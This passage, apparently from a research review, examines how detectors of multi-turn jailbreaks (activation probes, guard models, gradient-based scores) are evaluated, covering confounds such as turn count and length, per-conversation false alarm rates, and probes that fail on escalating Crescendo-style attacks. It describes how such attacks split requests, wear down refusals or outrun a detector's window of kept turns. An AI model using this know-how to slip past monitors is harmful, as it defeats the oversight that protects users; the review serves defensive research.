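*DailySafe* (2026) is a good template for the swapped-history control, although it tests chat models' replies and not detectors. It includes 60 pairs of conversations that differ in only one earlier user message. In one pair, the user plans to drive into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, in a vehicle that is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17% of trials when the risk was present and 85% when it was not. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3% and 73%, respectively. Current chat models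 can clearly use this kind of context, so a detector's failure on such pairs can't be explained by the task being impossible.

Results on these pairs need to cover both the harmful and the harmless dialogues. In the 60 pairs that Yu and colleagues wrote, one classifier flagged 48% of the harmful dialogues when it saw only the final utterance and 58% when it saw the whole dialogue. The share of harmless dialogues it flagged also rose, from 48% to 72%, so the extra text had made it more likely to flag any dialogue, harmful or not.

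Swapping the history must also change the correct label, which it doesn't do for some topics. Zheng and colleagues reused queries from CASE-Bench, which pairs each query with a safe and an unsafe context, but dropped four of its 45 categories. In one, crimes against children, annotators had judged every query unsafe in both contexts. In the other three, including evading law enforcement, their judgments did not differ significantly between the two contexts.

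The assistant's earlier replies may also reveal the label. If the assistant has already refused twice, a detector can do well by recognising refusals. *DailySafe* keeps the earlier replies the same within each pair, and in half the pairs they are neutral acknowledgments. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of how models' own replies affect their later performance, replaces every earlier reply with "Acknowledged." This keeps the number of turns but shortens the history, so the researchers checked the effect of length separately. A comparison of detectors could also replace the earlier replies and check the effect of length.

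Word counts are a demanding version of the topic-only baseline because they include vocabulary as well as subject, though not word order. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection without using any activations. A probe's score of 0.95 on such a test is therefore very little evidence that it detects more than vocabulary. Vocabulary also causes false alarms. When Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

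The same control can also favour probes. McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-frequency classifier on the same synthetic conversations as their probes. It did significantly worse than their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, so that probe had learned more about high-stakes conversations than which words they tend to contain.

Pairing each harmful conversation with a similar harmless one removes several shortcuts a detector could use. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, the two conversations in a pair share a scenario and have the same number of user turns, but one continues towards a safe goal. Both conversations need to be in the same split of the data. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a detector may score well or badly because it learned the scenario in training. Such overlap is easy to miss. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests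 in one published test set also appeared in its training set.

Harmless conversations that researchers generate for a test tend to be too easy to classify. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* compares 537 multi-turn attacks with two sets of harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first set, 183 chats about everyday subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. These were shorter and cleaner than the attacks, and the paper concludes that using them overstated the detector's performance. The second set contained 2,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset, matched to the attacks' distribution of lengths. Real chats contain abrupt changes of subject, pasted text and odd requests, which can cause false positives in a detector whose only harmless examples were polite questions about everyday subjects.

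### How turn count alone can give a perfect score

Differences in conversation length can make a test of detectors badly misleading. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents 1,400 multi-turn attacks, written to test how models reply, in which the last question refers back to earlier turns, for example with a pronoun. Mishra and colleagues examined a later collection of 1,800 conversations based on this work as a possible test for detectors. All 750 positive cases, in which the user escalates gradually, have three user turns, and all 1,050 negative cases have one, so a detector could separate them just by counting turns.

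Suppose a detector scores each conversation by its number of user turns and ignores the text. Every positive conversation has three user turns and every negative one has one, so the positive conversation scores higher in all 750 × 1,050 = 787,500 positive-negative pairs. The AUROC is therefore 1.0, and a threshold of two turns makes no errors. A probe could also separate the classes by turn count, because the chat template inserts a marker at the start of every turn.

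On these conversations, Mishra and colleagues' simplest session score, a weighted sum of three signals including drift from the opening topic, had an AUROC of 0.9999, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcripts. The labels explain part of this difference, because many of the negative conversations are direct attacks in a single message. These are harmful too, so a judge that looks for harm should flag them.

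Mishra and colleagues then compared the 750 escalating conversations with 132 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, all with exactly three user turns. The weighted sum's AUROC dropped to 0.083, meaning it ranked the harmless chat above the attack in about 92% of pairs, because ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do. Even this comparison isn't fully controlled, since the attacks and harmless chats come from different collections, which a detector could learn to tell apart. For their main results, the researchers generated their own conversations, with the same number of turns and matching topics.

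A detector can still infer a conversation's length after turn count is removed from its inputs. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, treated each of 7,525 automated attacks as a path through a space of text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning or vocabulary of each message) and used the path's shape to predict whether the attack would succeed. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, but successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Removing the turn count left the AUROC at 0.991 because total path length carried the same information. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 only when they compared conversations over the same six turns.

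That fix left only 2,926 conversations, of which 22% were successful attacks, compared with 70% in the full set. It removed the quick successes, so the two AUROC figures describe different populations as well as different amounts of length information. Collecting conversations of matched length from the start avoids this problem. Doing so matters even more for probes, because activations have no separate entry for turn count that a researcher could delete.

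### Counting errors per conversation

A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless it is stated as per turn or per conversation. Suppose a detector scores every turn, raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless turns, and flags a conversation at the first alarm. If false alarms are independent across turns, the detector flags 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless ten-turn conversations.

| Turns in the harmless conversation | Chance of at least one false alarm |
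|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Alarms within one conversation are rarely independent. If a nurse's questions about overdoses set off the detector, they will probably do so at several turns. Gao gives limits that hold however the alarms are related. With a per-turn rate p and n turns, the rate per conversation lies between p and np, capped at 100%. For ten turns at 5%, the rate is between 5%, when the alarms always fall in the same conversations, and 50%, when no conversation has more than one. A provider can't work out from the per-turn rate alone where in that range its own traffic lies.

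Repeated scoring also gives a detector more chances to catch harm and to raise false alarms. If a probe scores each of ten turns and a text classifier scores the finished conversation once, both at a 5% false positive rate per score, the probe will probably catch more harmful conversations. The comparison should instead give both the same false positive rate per conversation. For the probe, this means setting the threshold so that its highest score exceeds the threshold in only 5% of harmless conversations. If the ten turns were independent, the per-turn rate would have to be about 0.5%. The same applies to a probe that scores every token and takes the maximum, which has thousands of chances in a long conversation.

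Setting a threshold of this kind requires enough harmless conversations. Suppose researchers collect m independent ones and set the threshold at the highest score among them. If future harmless conversations come from the same source, the chance that more than 5% of them will score above the threshold is at most 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 59. For a limit of 1%, the same calculation requires 299 conversations. Sixty pairs, the number in both *DailySafe* and Yu and colleagues' test, would be just enough for the first limit and far too few for the second.

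## Text classifiers that read the whole conversation

A text classifier can process a conversation in several ways, which differ in how much computation they need and which harms they miss. It can score each turn by itself, and the system keeps the highest score. It can read the whole transcript at once, or a shortened version. It can also convert each turn into a vector that represents its meaning and combine the vectors, either all together or one at a time as the conversation goes on.

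Attention compares every token with every other token in the same input, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a conversation of 24 turns of 256 tokens each. Reading the transcript as one input takes 6,144² comparisons per layer, or about 38 million, while reading the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million.

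| Method | Comparisons per layer | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score each turn and keep the highest score | 1.6 million | Harm that shows only across several turns |
| Read the whole transcript | 37.7 million | Early turns, if the transcript exceeds the input limit |
| Compress the transcript by 95%, then read it | 0.1 million | Anything the compression removed |
| Convert turns to vectors, then attend across them | 1.7 million | Text beyond the limits on turns and message length |
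| Update a running state after each turn | 1.6 million | Early details that the state no longer holds |

The rest of a model's computation grows only in proportion to length, so running times differ less than the figures in the table do.

### Reading the turns separately or together

Scoring each turn is the easiest method to add to an existing filter because the filter does not change. This method catches an explicit request in any turn but misses risk that builds up across turns that each look harmless.

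A classifier that reads the whole transcript can in principle detect both kinds of harm. But if the provider wants to step in before the conversation ends, it has to run the classifier again after each turn. In the 24-turn example, the repeated readings add up to 321 million comparisons per layer, unless the classifier stores and reuses its earlier computations. Some systems reduce the computation by keeping only the most recent turns. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can evade these systems by spreading the attack over more turns than they keep.

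A guard model adapted to conversations may still fail to stop attacks that unfold over several turns. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran seven automated multi-turn attacks against Llama 3.1 8B on 120 harmful tasks. The attacks succeeded on 74.9% of tasks on average when the model had no extra defence, and on 55.1% when a multi-turn adaptation of Llama Guard 3 protected it. The guard cut the success rate of one attack, which starts with small requests and builds on them, from 80.8% to 25.8%, but it reduced the success rate of another, called Chain-of-Attacks, only from 98.3% to 94.2%.

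The researchers then trained the assistant's own model to write an assessment of the whole conversation before each reply. The model weighs a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent, then gives a risk score from 1 to 5. Attack success fell to 14.5%, and the model still complied fully with about 93% of harmless but sensitive prompts, the same as before. This suggests the conversations contained usable evidence that Llama Guard 3 missed, although the training also changed how the model answers. The assessments averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack, making every reply slower and more expensive.

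### Compressing the conversation first

Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trained guard models on a shortened version of each conversation. The method, M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), discards the assistant's replies and puts the user's messages in a single list. Kim tried hyphenated lists, numbered lists and a format that resembles Python code. On SafeDialBench, a collection of 2,037 multi-turn attacks, the hyphenated list cut the average input for one guard model from 3,231 tokens to 173.

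Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, once with the full text and once with each format. The table gives the share of SafeDialBench attacks that each version caught, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
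| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Compression hurt performance in eight of the nine cases. The exception is Qwen3Guard with hyphens, whose recall (the share of attacks caught) was 39 percentage points higher than that of the version trained on full conversations. That gain is hard to trust because recall was only 33.6% when numbers replaced the hyphens, a change that leaves the content the same. The full-conversation version of Qwen3Guard also scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs, which is odd because the same change of random seed moved Llama Guard's recall between 65.8% and 91.5%. Kim gives no false positive rate for SafeDialBench, so a model that flagged every conversation would get a perfect score.

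A smaller test included 93 harmless conversations as well as 102 attacks. Llama Guard 3 with hyphens caught 98.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.1% of the harmless conversations. The same model and format caught only about a quarter of the attacks on SafeDialBench, so success on one collection of attacks is weak evidence of success on another.

Kim also reports that compression reduced the number of training tokens 93-fold, from 15.7 million to 169,000. Much of this reduction depends on how Kim counts the tokens needed without compression. For a conversation of ten exchanges with 100 tokens in each message, Kim assumes that the developer first has to generate the assistant's replies, which takes 10,000 input tokens, and then trains on every partial version of the conversation, which takes another 11,000. The compressed list takes 1,000. A developer who already has the replies and trains only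 on the finished conversation would need 2,000 tokens, so compression would only halve the number.

Discarding the replies also removes context. If the assistant has offered three plans and the user answers "Do the second one", the list doesn't show what the second plan was. Kim acknowledges that the method may fail to detect when a model has begun to comply with a harmful request.

### Combining vectors from each turn

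Hu and colleagues designed a detector that keeps the replies but avoids reading the transcript as one long input. It works in four steps:

1. A text encoder with 278 million parameters reads each turn separately, up to 256 tokens. It produces one summary vector for the turn and one vector for each token.
2. A smaller transformer applies attention across the summary vectors, with added information about speaker and order. It can therefore relate a request to a refusal several turns earlier.
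3. The same transformer also attends to the individual token vectors, so it can pick up a phrase that the summaries blur.
4. A final layer turns the result into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to produce content it would normally refuse.

The researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False positive rate |
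|---|---|---|
| Attention across turns | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Mean of the turn vectors | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The detector that averages the turn vectors is the most informative comparison because it had the same kind of encoder. Compared with averaging, attention across turns raised recall by 16.5 points and reduced false alarms. Averaging dilutes a single harmful turn in a long conversation, as it does with a probe's token scores.

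The lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence for the design. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on labelled conversations, many from the same collections as the test, while Claude had only a prompt. Some collections count attempted jailbreaks and others only successful ones, and a detector can learn these labelling rules from training. The Llama baseline, which the researchers call "Concatenation", reads only the last four turns, so it isn't a full-context classifier.

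About 81% of the harmless test conversations came from four general chat collections that supplied none of the jailbreaks. The detector may therefore have learned partly to tell the collections apart. The researchers added harmless conversations that resemble attacks, including 278 very long ones, to make that harder. They also removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set. The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns, although some test conversations had up to 102.

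### Keeping a running state

A recurrent network avoids rereading old turns by storing what it has learned from them in a vector of fixed length, called its state. Albrethsen and colleagues use a type called a gated recurrent unit. After each turn, it updates the state:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ,

where hₜ₋₁ is the old state, h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new one, computed from the current turn and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old value the network replaces. A classifier then reads the new state together with the vector for the current turn, so that one explicit request can raise the score even after a harmless history.

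With this update, the network can also lose earlier information. Suppose one entry of the state rises to 0.8 after a suspicious opening, and five harmless turns follow, each with a candidate value of 0 and z = 0.3. The entry falls to 0.8 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.13. The network can learn to keep z near zero for important information, but it has to select what to keep before it processes the later turns. A classifier that reads the whole transcript can use an early detail once a later message makes it relevant.

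The complete system adds less than 20 milliseconds on a T4, a modest data-centre GPU. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for both Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. The test contained 210 jailbreaks with a median of seven turns and 800 harmless conversations with a median of four. A recurrent network can learn to track conversation length, so part of the system's lead may come from the jailbreaks being longer.

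### CRA-Bench: harmful sessions with harmless twins

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to test detectors on sessions of equal length. The first version has 1,200 sessions of eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and each of these is paired with a harmless session on a matching topic. In the harmful sessions, the user divides a forbidden request into pieces, wears down the assistant's refusals, or collects details about a person. For a second version, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates to make the wording more varied. The researchers later expanded it to 2,000 sessions by adding harmful requests to a fictional persona created by the user and harmful requests buried among long harmless ones.

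Their own approach tracks three signals over a session:

- **Drift** is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a vector for the user's opening intent and one for the current state of the conversation. It is 0 if the two point in the same direction.
- **Information accumulation** measures how complete a profile of each person or organisation the assistant's replies have revealed, with more weight for sensitive details.
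- **Compliance gradient** measures whether refusals are becoming rarer. It is the slope of a line through the recent refusals, with the sign reversed.

The second signal rises slowly at first and then steeply. For one person with six equally sensitive attributes, the formula reduces to the cube of the share of attributes revealed. One attribute gives a score of 0.005, three give 0.125 and all six give 1.

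A weighted sum of the signals had an AUROC of only 0.598 on the first version. It ranked sessions perfectly when the user wore down refusals and almost perfectly (0.985) when the user split a request into parts. When the user collected personal details, it scored 0.159, so it usually ranked the harmless twin as more dangerous. In those harmless twins, the user asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, while the harmful sessions used fictional people, and the software recognised more names and places in the harmless sessions.

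The researchers also trained CRA-Net, a small recurrent network that reads the three signals along with other features of each turn. It scored 0.993 on the first version but 0.829 on the paraphrased one, so it had relied partly on fixed wording. A variant trained to ignore the type of harm scored 0.919 on both. Unfamiliar kinds of harm were a bigger problem. When CRA-Net was trained on two of the original kinds and tested on the third, it scored 1.000 on worn-down refusals, 0.447 on divided requests and 0.000 on collected details, where it ranked every harmful session below every harmless one.

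Language models that read the full transcript did much better, even without training on CRA-Bench. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.000 on both three-kind versions. On the five-kind version, Llama Guard 3 (1B parameters) scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard (0.6B) scored 0.992. Small guard models can therefore detect this kind of accumulated harm, at least in sessions built from templates. The test may require little use of context, because the divided requests end with the user asking for the pieces to be put together.

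These results also weaken the case for CRA-Net on speed. The network took only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but computing its three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 read a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, so running it after every turn would take only slightly longer than computing the signals. However, CRA-Net's signals help a reviewer see why a session was suspicious, unlike a bare verdict from a guard model.

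### A test with conversations from other sources

To test whether these results hold for less artificial conversations, Mishra and colleagues assembled 750 harmful and 222 harmless ones, each with three user turns. They describe the attacks as human-written. None of the detectors had been trained on this set.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, variant trained to ignore the type of harm | 0.929 |
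| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.063 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were almost equal on the synthetic sessions but differed by 0.30 here. A comparison between a probe and "a full-context guard model" could therefore favor either one, depending on which guard model the researchers chose.

CRA-Net was less usable than its AUROC suggests. At the threshold the researchers had set on synthetic sessions, it caught 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. It still scored most attacks higher than most harmless chats, but nearly all the scores had shifted below the threshold. A provider would need harmless conversations from its own service to set a new threshold.

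Two of the results for Qwen3Guard are inconsistent. Mishra and colleagues also report that it flagged every harmless chat at a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks. If that were the highest such threshold, at least a tenth of the attacks would score no higher than the lowest-scoring harmless chat, and the AUROC could be at most 0.95, counting ties as half. Either the reported AUROC or the false positive rate is probably wrong.

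All the harmful conversations came from CoSafe and all the harmless ones from ShareGPT. In CoSafe's original form, the number of turns revealed the label. Equal turn counts remove that shortcut but not differences in subject, style or the model that wrote the replies. Qwen3Guard could not have learned these differences from the test's labels, but it could still have benefited from them. If ShareGPT users mostly asked about everyday subjects, a classifier that reacted to dangerous topics would do well without following how the conversations developed.

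### How much the earlier turns improve accuracy

There is no reliable general figure for how much accuracy rises when the same classifier reads the full conversation instead of only the final message. Mishra and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Kim could have measured this by also running their classifiers on the final message alone, but they did not. The two closest measurements are a gain of 12 percentage points and a loss of 7.

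The detector in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* did better when it scored each user turn together with the earlier ones. The attacks replace words according to a code and spread their instructions over several turns, so a single turn may contain only part of the request. The detector compares a vector for the text with typical harmful and harmless examples. The test set had 568 harmful and 328 harmless conversations. The reported rates imply that including the earlier turns led to 96 fewer false alarms and 12 more detected attacks. Recall was already about 94% without the earlier turns, so the main benefit was in recognizing harmless conversations, about half of which contained harmful or toxic vocabulary.

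That gain may overstate the value of context. The researchers had chosen the detector's threshold using complete prompts, which are more like an accumulated history than a single turn. A separate threshold for single turns might have removed some of the false alarms. The gain is also measured against scoring every turn separately, not against scoring only the final message.

Two other studies compare shorter inputs with longer ones, but neither isolates the effect of earlier turns. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on examples derived from more than 150 safety policies. After excluding five models that performed very poorly, they compared results on conversations with results on single statements and instructions in two areas. F1 was higher on conversations for 12 of the 14 remaining models in code generation and for 13 of 14 in cybersecurity, with an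 average improvement of more than 5%. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the richer context, but the conversations and the single requests were different test items, so the conversations may have contained clearer signs of harm. Testing the same conversations with and without their earlier turns would show whether the context helped.

*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, divides harmful tasks into steps and gives guard models a growing number of them, so the task stays the same while the text gets longer. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.1% of the tasks from the first step, 11.6% from the first two and 27.0% from all the steps. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 2.3% from the first step and 16.6% from all of them. Both models therefore missed most of the tasks even when given every step. These figures cover only harmful tasks, so they don't show whether the models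 recognised the combined purpose or just became more likely to flag longer inputs.

In *Calling the Bluff*, accuracy on 60 matched pairs of dialogues fell 7 points, from 50% to 43%, when the classifier was given the whole dialogue. The extra text made the harmful subject clearer, but the label depended on whether the speaker supported or opposed it.

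## What a model's internal states register as a conversation escalates

A developer can choose whether to give a text classifier the earlier turns, but a probe on the assistant's own model reads activations that already depend on those turns by the final message. Showing that these activations also mark a conversation as harmful once harm has built up requires different evidence.

Researchers only have to change a conversation's history, keep the later text the same, and check that the activations change to show that context affects them, which is true of practically any chat model. Showing that the activations mark the conversation as harmful requires a probe that scores harmful conversations above harmless ones of similar length and subject. That result can hold for one model or kind of attack and not for another.

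Researchers usually test this on escalating conversations, in which the user starts with harmless-looking questions and moves in small steps towards a request the model would refuse if the user made it outright. Several of the experiments below use Crescendo, a published attack of this type.

### Probes trained on single exchanges

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft studied Crescendo on two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One was the original, and the other had circuit breakers, a defence that fine-tunes the model so that harmful content produces activations at right angles to the original model's, which disrupts the answer. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks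 still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

To see what happens inside the model during such an attack, the researchers trained probes, which were small neural networks with two hidden layers, on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one prompt and one response. They labeled every response token as harmful or harmless to match its exchange and used each token as a training example. The probes had a test accuracy of 0.997 on the original model and 0.999 on the version with circuit breakers.

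The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final, harmful response fixed while they varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. As they added turns, the probes tended to label a smaller share of the response's tokens as harmful. The share usually dropped sharply when the input grew from one turn to two.

The tokens were identical each time, so this is good evidence that context changes the activations. Surprisingly, the probes' harm scores for the response were lower with the longer history, even though that history contained more evidence of what the user was after.

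Three further comparisons help to narrow down the cause:

- When the researchers put the whole conversation into a single user message, the results were nearly identical. The markers that attribute earlier replies to the assistant therefore made almost no difference.
- When they stopped the model's earlier replies from influencing the final response, the harmful share rose in some conversations and barely changed in others.
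- When they replaced the history with a plain statement of the attacker's aim, the harmful share rose consistently.

The probes seem to have responded mostly to whether the preceding text contained an openly harmful request. Crescendo avoids making one.

The experiment covers only five conversations, all successful attacks that the researchers carried out by hand, on two versions of one model. It included no harmless conversations of the same length for comparison, so the length of the history alone might lower the harmful share. The test accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers split their data at random by token, which allows neighbouring tokens of one response to land in both the training and test sets. Finally, the probes read the response, which doesn't exist yet when a detector has to judge the request.

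A more basic limit is that the probes were trained only on single exchanges, not conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected some difference between the training data and the attacks other than harmfulness. The result shows that such probes can fail on conversations, but the activations may still contain the information a better probe would need.

### How a probe can fail when the information is present

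Suppose that a model's activations have only two entries, with these average values:

| | Single prompt | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A probe trained on single prompts learns to score them by the first entry, because the second is always zero in its training data. In long conversations, it gives harmful cases −1 and harmless ones 0, so it ranks every harmful case below every harmless one. A probe trained on these conversations would use the second entry and separate the two groups perfectly.

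*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a real case that looks much like this. Its probes were trained to detect underspecified questions, which lack details the model needs to answer them, rather than harmful ones. In a conversation, the user may supply those details later. Probes trained on single questions had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations for three of the four models tested. Probes trained on activations from conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, and the direction that separated the classes lay 57 to 81 degrees away from everything the single-question probes had used.

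The old probes' AUROC of 0.20 is worse than guessing, but reversing their ranking would give 0.80, so their scores did contain information about the label. Some of the 0.93 may have come from shortcuts, though, because a word-frequency classifier on the user's messages could also predict part of the label, as could the design of the conversations.

What a direction represents can also change within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model took on an unusual role, such as claiming to be conscious. The probe continued to score true answers above false ones on general science questions, but it came to score false answers as more factual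 on questions about the conversation's topic.

The model's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness, scored with the researchers' answer key, fell from 86% before the conversation on that subject to 36% afterwards. So the probe may have been tracking whichever answer suited the model's current role, which matched the facts only while the role was ordinary. When the model argued both sides of a debate in turn, the margin swung back and forth.

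Lampinen and colleagues found that an "ethics" direction reversed after a user declared that it was opposite day and the model gave a few inverted answers. This was the closest they came to testing a direction for harm. If a harm direction behaved the same way, a probe trained on isolated prompts could give its lowest harm scores in the conversations where the model had moved furthest from its usual role. The changes were largest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat smaller at 12 billion and slight at 4 billion. Results from an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore understate how much activations shift in larger ones.

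Even for single prompts, probes do not all find the same harm direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models with only 100 labelled examples of each. But taking activations from the last token gave a direction nearly perpendicular to the one found by taking the maximum over all tokens at the same layer. Moving from single prompts to long conversations is a bigger change than switching extraction methods, and the paper does not establish whether its results hold for such conversations.

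Text classifiers have the same difficulty. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) took classifiers fine-tuned on single prompts and ran them on 2,400 conversations. One classifier missed 23% of the attacks and flagged 59% of the harmless conversations when it read each conversation in full. When it scored the turns separately, it missed 12% and flagged 86%. Combining nine classifiers raised F1 on full conversations from 0.64 to 0.70, which was still below the classifiers' results on single prompts. Comparing a probe with a text classifier is therefore unfair if only one of them was trained on conversations.

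### A detector that reads gradients

The largest test of a single-prompt detector on conversations used gradients instead of activations. Activations are the values a model computes as it processes text. A gradient describes how the model's error on a target text would change if each weight changed slightly, and computing it requires an extra backward pass through the network.

GradSafe, the detector in question, adds the reply "Sure" to the user's text and computes the gradient of the model's error on that reply. The method assumes that harmful requests all push a small set of safety-critical weights in a similar direction, and that harmless requests do not. Averaging the gradients of known harmful prompts gives a reference vector. The score for a new text x is

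S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe),

where g(x) is the gradient for x on those weights, g_unsafe is the reference, and cos is the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle).

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues applied this score to conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. Using only the user's messages, they either scored every run of one or more consecutive messages and took the highest score, or joined all the messages and scored them once. They compared the 537 human-written attacks with the 2,000 length-matched WildChat chats. The table gives the AUROCs, and results for 149 successful Crescendo conversations and for a second model.

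| User messages per score | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful automated attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All, scored once | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On the human-written attacks, the detector did best with no context. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 51% of the attacks when it scored messages one at a time and 32% when it scored the full history.

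Setting a usable threshold was even harder. The three-message version had an AUROC of 0.984 against the simpler set of harmless chats written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best threshold flagged 8.7% of those chats. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. Some of these flags may have been reasonable, because the researchers manually checked the WildChat sample and found jailbreak templates and other adversarial text, which they kept and counted as harmless. But the flag rate is too high for the detector to be useful, however the borderline cases are labeled.

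When the detector scored three messages at a time, it ranked an ordinary chat above a successful automated attack in about 70% of pairs. Length may explain part of this. The WildChat sample matched the human-written attacks in length, and many of those were long, whereas the successful automated attacks had a median of three user messages. Almost two-thirds of the harmless chats were longer than that, so they had more chances to produce a high score. Those extra chances can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was just as low when the detector scored each history once.

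Sheta and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because it did not receive the assistant's replies. In a successful escalation, the user's messages are often neutral and formal, and the harmful content first appears in those replies. A probe on the assistant's activations would normally have access to the replies through attention, so it may not fail in the same way.

The same restriction applies to their text baseline, Llama Guard 3, which normally reads both sides of a conversation but here received only the user's messages. On the human-written attacks, it had an AUROC of 0.453 when it read three user messages at a time and 0.441 when it read all of them. On the successful automated attacks, the figures were 0.148 and 0.194. WildChat also contains adversarial material, which would count against any classifier that flagged it. Sheta and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow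 task, not to a general weakness of the model. The figure of 0.45 is very weak evidence of how a full-context classifier would perform.

### Does added history dilute the signal?

Sheta and colleagues attribute the advantage of short inputs to the harmless messages in longer ones, which dilute the gradient and pull it away from the reference.

In this example, the reference vector is (1, 0) and, for simplicity, a conversation's gradient is the sum of its messages' gradients. An attack has five harmless messages, each contributing (0, 1), and one harmful message contributing (4, 3). A legitimate chat about a sensitive medical subject has six messages, each contributing (3, 4).

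| | Highest score of any message | Score of all six together |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Medical chat | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The attack ranks above the medical chat when each message is scored separately, but below it when each conversation is scored as a whole. The attack's whole-conversation gradient is (4, 8), which has a cosine of only 0.45. Adding up the medical chat's gradients doesn't lower its cosine, because they all point the same way. Dilution can therefore reverse the ranking of two conversations as well as make their scores harder to tell apart.

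Several results fit this account. On Llama, AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.736 as the input grew from one message to seven, although the number of scores per conversation stayed the same. Scoring one message at a time also worked best for every type of human-written attack with enough examples to analyse.

The results by length support dilution less clearly. In conversations with at least seven user messages, scoring single messages gave an AUROC of 0.862, and scoring the full history gave 0.741. This gap is wider than in the whole sample, as dilution would predict, but it widened because single messages did better in long conversations. The full history did about as well as it did overall, although dilution should have lowered its score. Perhaps longer attacks contain more openly harmful messages, which would offset the dilution.

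For the automated attacks, dilution can explain the fall from 0.502 to about 0.3 as the input grew, but not why the detector was already performing at chance when the input contained no history.

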